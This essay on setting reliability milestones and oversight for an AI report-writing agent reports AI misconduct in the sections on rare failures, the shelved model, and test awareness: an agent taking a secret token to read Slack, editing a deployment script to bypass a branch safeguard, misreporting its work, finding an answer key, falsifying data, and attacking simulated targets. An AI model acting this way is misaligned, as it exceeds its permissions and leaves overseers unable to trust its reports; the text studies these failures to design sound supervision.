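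### Test tasks and real work

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If half of the clients' records are messy but only a fifth of the test records are, the agent will have a lower success rate on real reports than on the test, even if the grader made no mistakes.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, evidence, and an "operational envelope", the range of users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds. For the reporting agent, the envelope might be quarterly reports for existing clients, prepared from records in the usual format. The milestone would then not show whether the agent is reliable for a new client who sends scanned invoices.

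Small differences matter as well as large ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others with known errors. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

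| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing the results, the actions and the cost | All models often passed a task in one run and failed it in another |
| Robustness | Simulated tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but rewording hurt some of them badly |
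| Predictability | The agent's confidence in its answer, compared with the result | Recent models judged their average success better, but on GAIA they did not get better at telling which answers were wrong |
| Safety | A model's review of the transcripts for broken rules and their severity | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation |

The researchers measured consistency by averaging (2pᵢ − 1)² over the tasks, where pᵢ is the share of runs of task i that succeed. The two agents compared earlier both have an 80% success rate, but the one that always passes the same 40 tasks scores 1, while the one that passes each task four times in five scores 0.36. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average, so the study probably makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are.

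Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Part of this gap is harmless because most models already scored near the maximum on tool faults and data formats, with little room to improve. The inconsistent results are more worrying. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. The study covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other agents could have quite different profiles.

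Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is reliable, but no current agent always succeeds on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how easy they are to supervise. Suppose the company's agent gets 80 of 100 reports right and says it is confident about 50 of the 100. If 49 of those 50 and 31 of the others are correct, the company can send the confident half unread and check the rest. If 40 are correct in each half, the agent's confidence doesn't help the company choose which reports to check.

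The best test of this premise is a shadow run. For a few months, the agent and the accountant each prepare a report for every real request, and only the accountant's goes to the client. The company learns how often the agent would have been right and what mix of requests its clients send.

### Rare and severe failures

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, since it counts a misspelled heading and a leaked customer list as one failure each. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of such an action.

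Under the cost formula, severe failures must be rare before dropping a check saves money. If a leaked customer list would cost the company $100,000 and a $10 check on each report catches 90% of leaks, dropping the check saves money only when fewer than about 1 in 9,000 reports would leak data.

Ordinary testing can hardly show this. Let q be the chance of a severe failure on one task. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, the company can rule out only those values of q that make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is

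q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Independent trials without a severe failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

After 200 clean trials, the agent could still cause up to 15 severe failures in every 1,000 tasks. Even that limit is optimistic, because the company's 200 trials are four attempts at each of 50 tasks. If severe failures depend entirely on the task, the company has only 50 independent trials and the limit rises to 5.8%. Showing a rate below 1 in 9,000 would take about 27,000 clean trials, or more than 11 years at 200 reports a month. A single severe failure in that time would increase the number of trials needed by more than half.

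OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra redid the last turn of 54,218 coding conversations from the company's own staff, using simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 cases, about 1 in 1,600, as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. In one case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, the agent took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. An agent that does something like this once in 1,600 tasks has an 88% chance of completing 200 trials without doing it.

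The company can't run 27,000 trials, but it has two options that need fewer. One is to test the dangerous situation directly. Suppose the most likely cause of a leak is two clients with almost identical names, and this comes up in 1 report in 500. The company could write 200 different test tasks, each with such a pair. If the agent makes no mistakes in these tests, it probably confuses such clients less than 1.5% of the time, which would affect fewer than about 1 in 34,000 of all reports. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of accelerated testing, an established method in engineering, but it works only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

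The other option is to make the failure impossible. If the mail server delivers the agent's messages only when the report and the address belong to the same client, nobody has to estimate how often the agent would send a report to the wrong client. Pan and colleagues advise describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's while "restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account".

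### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better at completing tasks than its predecessors. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It could finish more difficult tasks from start to end without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

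Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A milestone based on task success alone would have supported releasing the model.

The two results may be connected. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that works around obstacles finishes more tasks, and a grader that checks only the outcome will reward this. In one simulated task from GPT-6 Astra's evaluation, a user asked the agent to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. The agent edited the deployment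 script to make an exception and tried again. If the attempt had worked, the agent would have passed a test that checked only whether the changes went live.

For the reporting agent, the equivalent would be a complete report built from records the agent had no permission to open. The company therefore needs a separate limit on such conduct, and a higher success rate shouldn't offset a breach.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

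Researchers worry that agents that can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may be careful only during the test and so look more reliable than they are. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and found the answer key. The paper defines the evaluation differential as the difference in a model's behaviour on the same task between a test it recognises and conditions that resemble real use.

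*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation will harm nobody. The sales-report test might therefore make the agent look more careful or more careless than it would be with real clients.

The newest models often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. In scenarios by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, the share was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of these scenarios, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The lower rate is an excellent result only if the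 model behaves the same way outside tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given so much recognition and only three days of testing.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed results. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on reasoning models with downloadable weights, such edits had little or no effect. When OpenAI compared its two models only on simulated tasks where neither had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

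The UK AI Security Institute found that the wording of GPT-6 Astra's instructions also affected its behaviour. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

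The company's clean trials are weaker evidence if the agent can tell when it is being tested. If it recognises half of its 200 trials as tests and behaves unusually well in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. The highest plausible rate of severe failures then doubles, from 1.5% to 3%.

A test built from real past requests, with real folder names and untidy emails, gives the agent fewer signs that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that if the task itself makes the agent suspicious, the same task will do so in real use, so the test is still a fair guide. The test may be a poor guide if something about the test environment reveals it. To find the source of the suspicion, the company can compare how often the agent mentions being tested in the harness and in its ordinary work. It can also check a random sample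 of real reports that the agent had no reason to think anyone would check, and compare their error rate with the rate in the harness.

### Wider permissions

The person who signs off the reports catches errors and also answers the agent's questions. In Anthropic's sample of half a million turns in which Claude Code stopped by itself, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice of approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. The agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If nobody is there to answer, the agent has to guess or stop. In the institute's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead when the only replies were automated messages.

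The work may also change. Once reports no longer take up the accountant's time, the sales team may ask for more reports, including more unusual ones. Anthropic's data fit this pattern but don't prove it. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People can't easily approve every step of a long job, so agents may get the most freedom on the tasks where they are most likely to go wrong.

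New permissions also add new kinds of failure. An agent that can only save a draft can't email it to the wrong client, so a test without a mail account doesn't measure the risk of that mistake. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments on groups of agents that pass work down a chain of command. In some, longer chains completed more tasks but exceeded their authority more often.

Errors can also build up. Suppose each quarterly report has a 5% chance of a new error and takes its opening totals from the previous one. If a person corrects each report before the next one, 5% of reports are wrong. If nobody does, about 19% of fourth-quarter reports are wrong (1 − 0.95⁴).

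To test this premise, the company should run the agent with exactly the permissions it would have, including an email account on a fake mail server, and with nobody answering its questions. It should also run several quarters in sequence, so that the agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work. If the agent stops and asks for help when a request is unclear, the company should record that separately from failure, because a careful employee would do the same.

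### A better milestone for the reporting agent

The owner could replace the single figure of 80% with a separate requirement for each kind of action:

| Action | Requirement | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Update the internal dashboard | Lower confidence bound above 60% | Staff report mistakes they notice |
| Email routine reports to existing clients | At most 4 failures in 181 new tasks, no severe ones, and a clean trial period | A person checks one report in five |
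| Email a new kind of report | None yet | A person approves every report |
| Change customer records | None yet | The agent edits a copy, and a person approves the changes |
| Send data to any other address | Never allowed | The mail server blocks the message |

The agent already meets the requirement for the dashboard, because the lower end of its interval is 71%. It is far from meeting the requirement for client reports. At an 80% success rate, it would fail about 36 of the 181 tasks.

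The figure of 181 comes from the cost formula, which put the limit for client reports at 5.6% errors. The company rounds this down to 5% and wants the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above 95%. An agent passes if it fails at most four of 181 independent tasks, with one trial on each. An agent whose true rate is 95% has just under a 5% chance of passing. An agent at 97% passes 37% of the time and one at 99% passes 96% of the time, so the milestone will hold back some agents whose true rate is above 95%. A larger test would hold back fewer. A test of 59 tasks with no failures allowed would also meet the confidence requirement, but an agent at 99% would pass it only 55% of the time.

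The company should write down the requirements and the test date before it sees any results, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. The owner should also decide in advance what counts as a severe failure. Examples might include sending one client's data to another, deleting records, opening files without permission and falsely claiming to have checked the figures.

The next step is a three-month supervised trial, in which the agent writes the emails and attaches the reports, and a person reads each one before releasing it. At 200 reports a month, if none of the 600 contains a severe failure, the company can put the rate below about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That is still far above 1 in 9,000, so the company must also rely on the mail server's block and the tests with similar client names. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest minimum standards for consistency and safety before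 an agent leaves a pilot project. OpenAI introduced a similar stage for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use inside the company before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

After the trial period, the accountant checks a random 40 of each month's 200 reports. If three or more are wrong, the agent goes back to needing approval for every report. An agent with a steady 2% error rate would trigger this rule by chance in about one month in 20. If the error rate rose to 10%, it would trigger the rule within the first month 78% of the time and within two months 95% of the time. A single severe failure suspends the arrangement immediately until the company has found the cause.

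Permission should also lapse when the agent changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy allowed to an agent. Each would apply to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them, with a quicker review for minor updates. Repeated renewal is awkward for an agent that keeps learning, such as the reporting agent, which added 128 skills in five months. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system makes to itself as a new version that needs testing. The company could freeze the skill library used for client reports and let the agent collect new skills in a separate copy. Once a quarter, the company would run the regression suite and severe-failure tests on the new version, and the accountant would go back to reading every report for the first few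 weeks after the switch.
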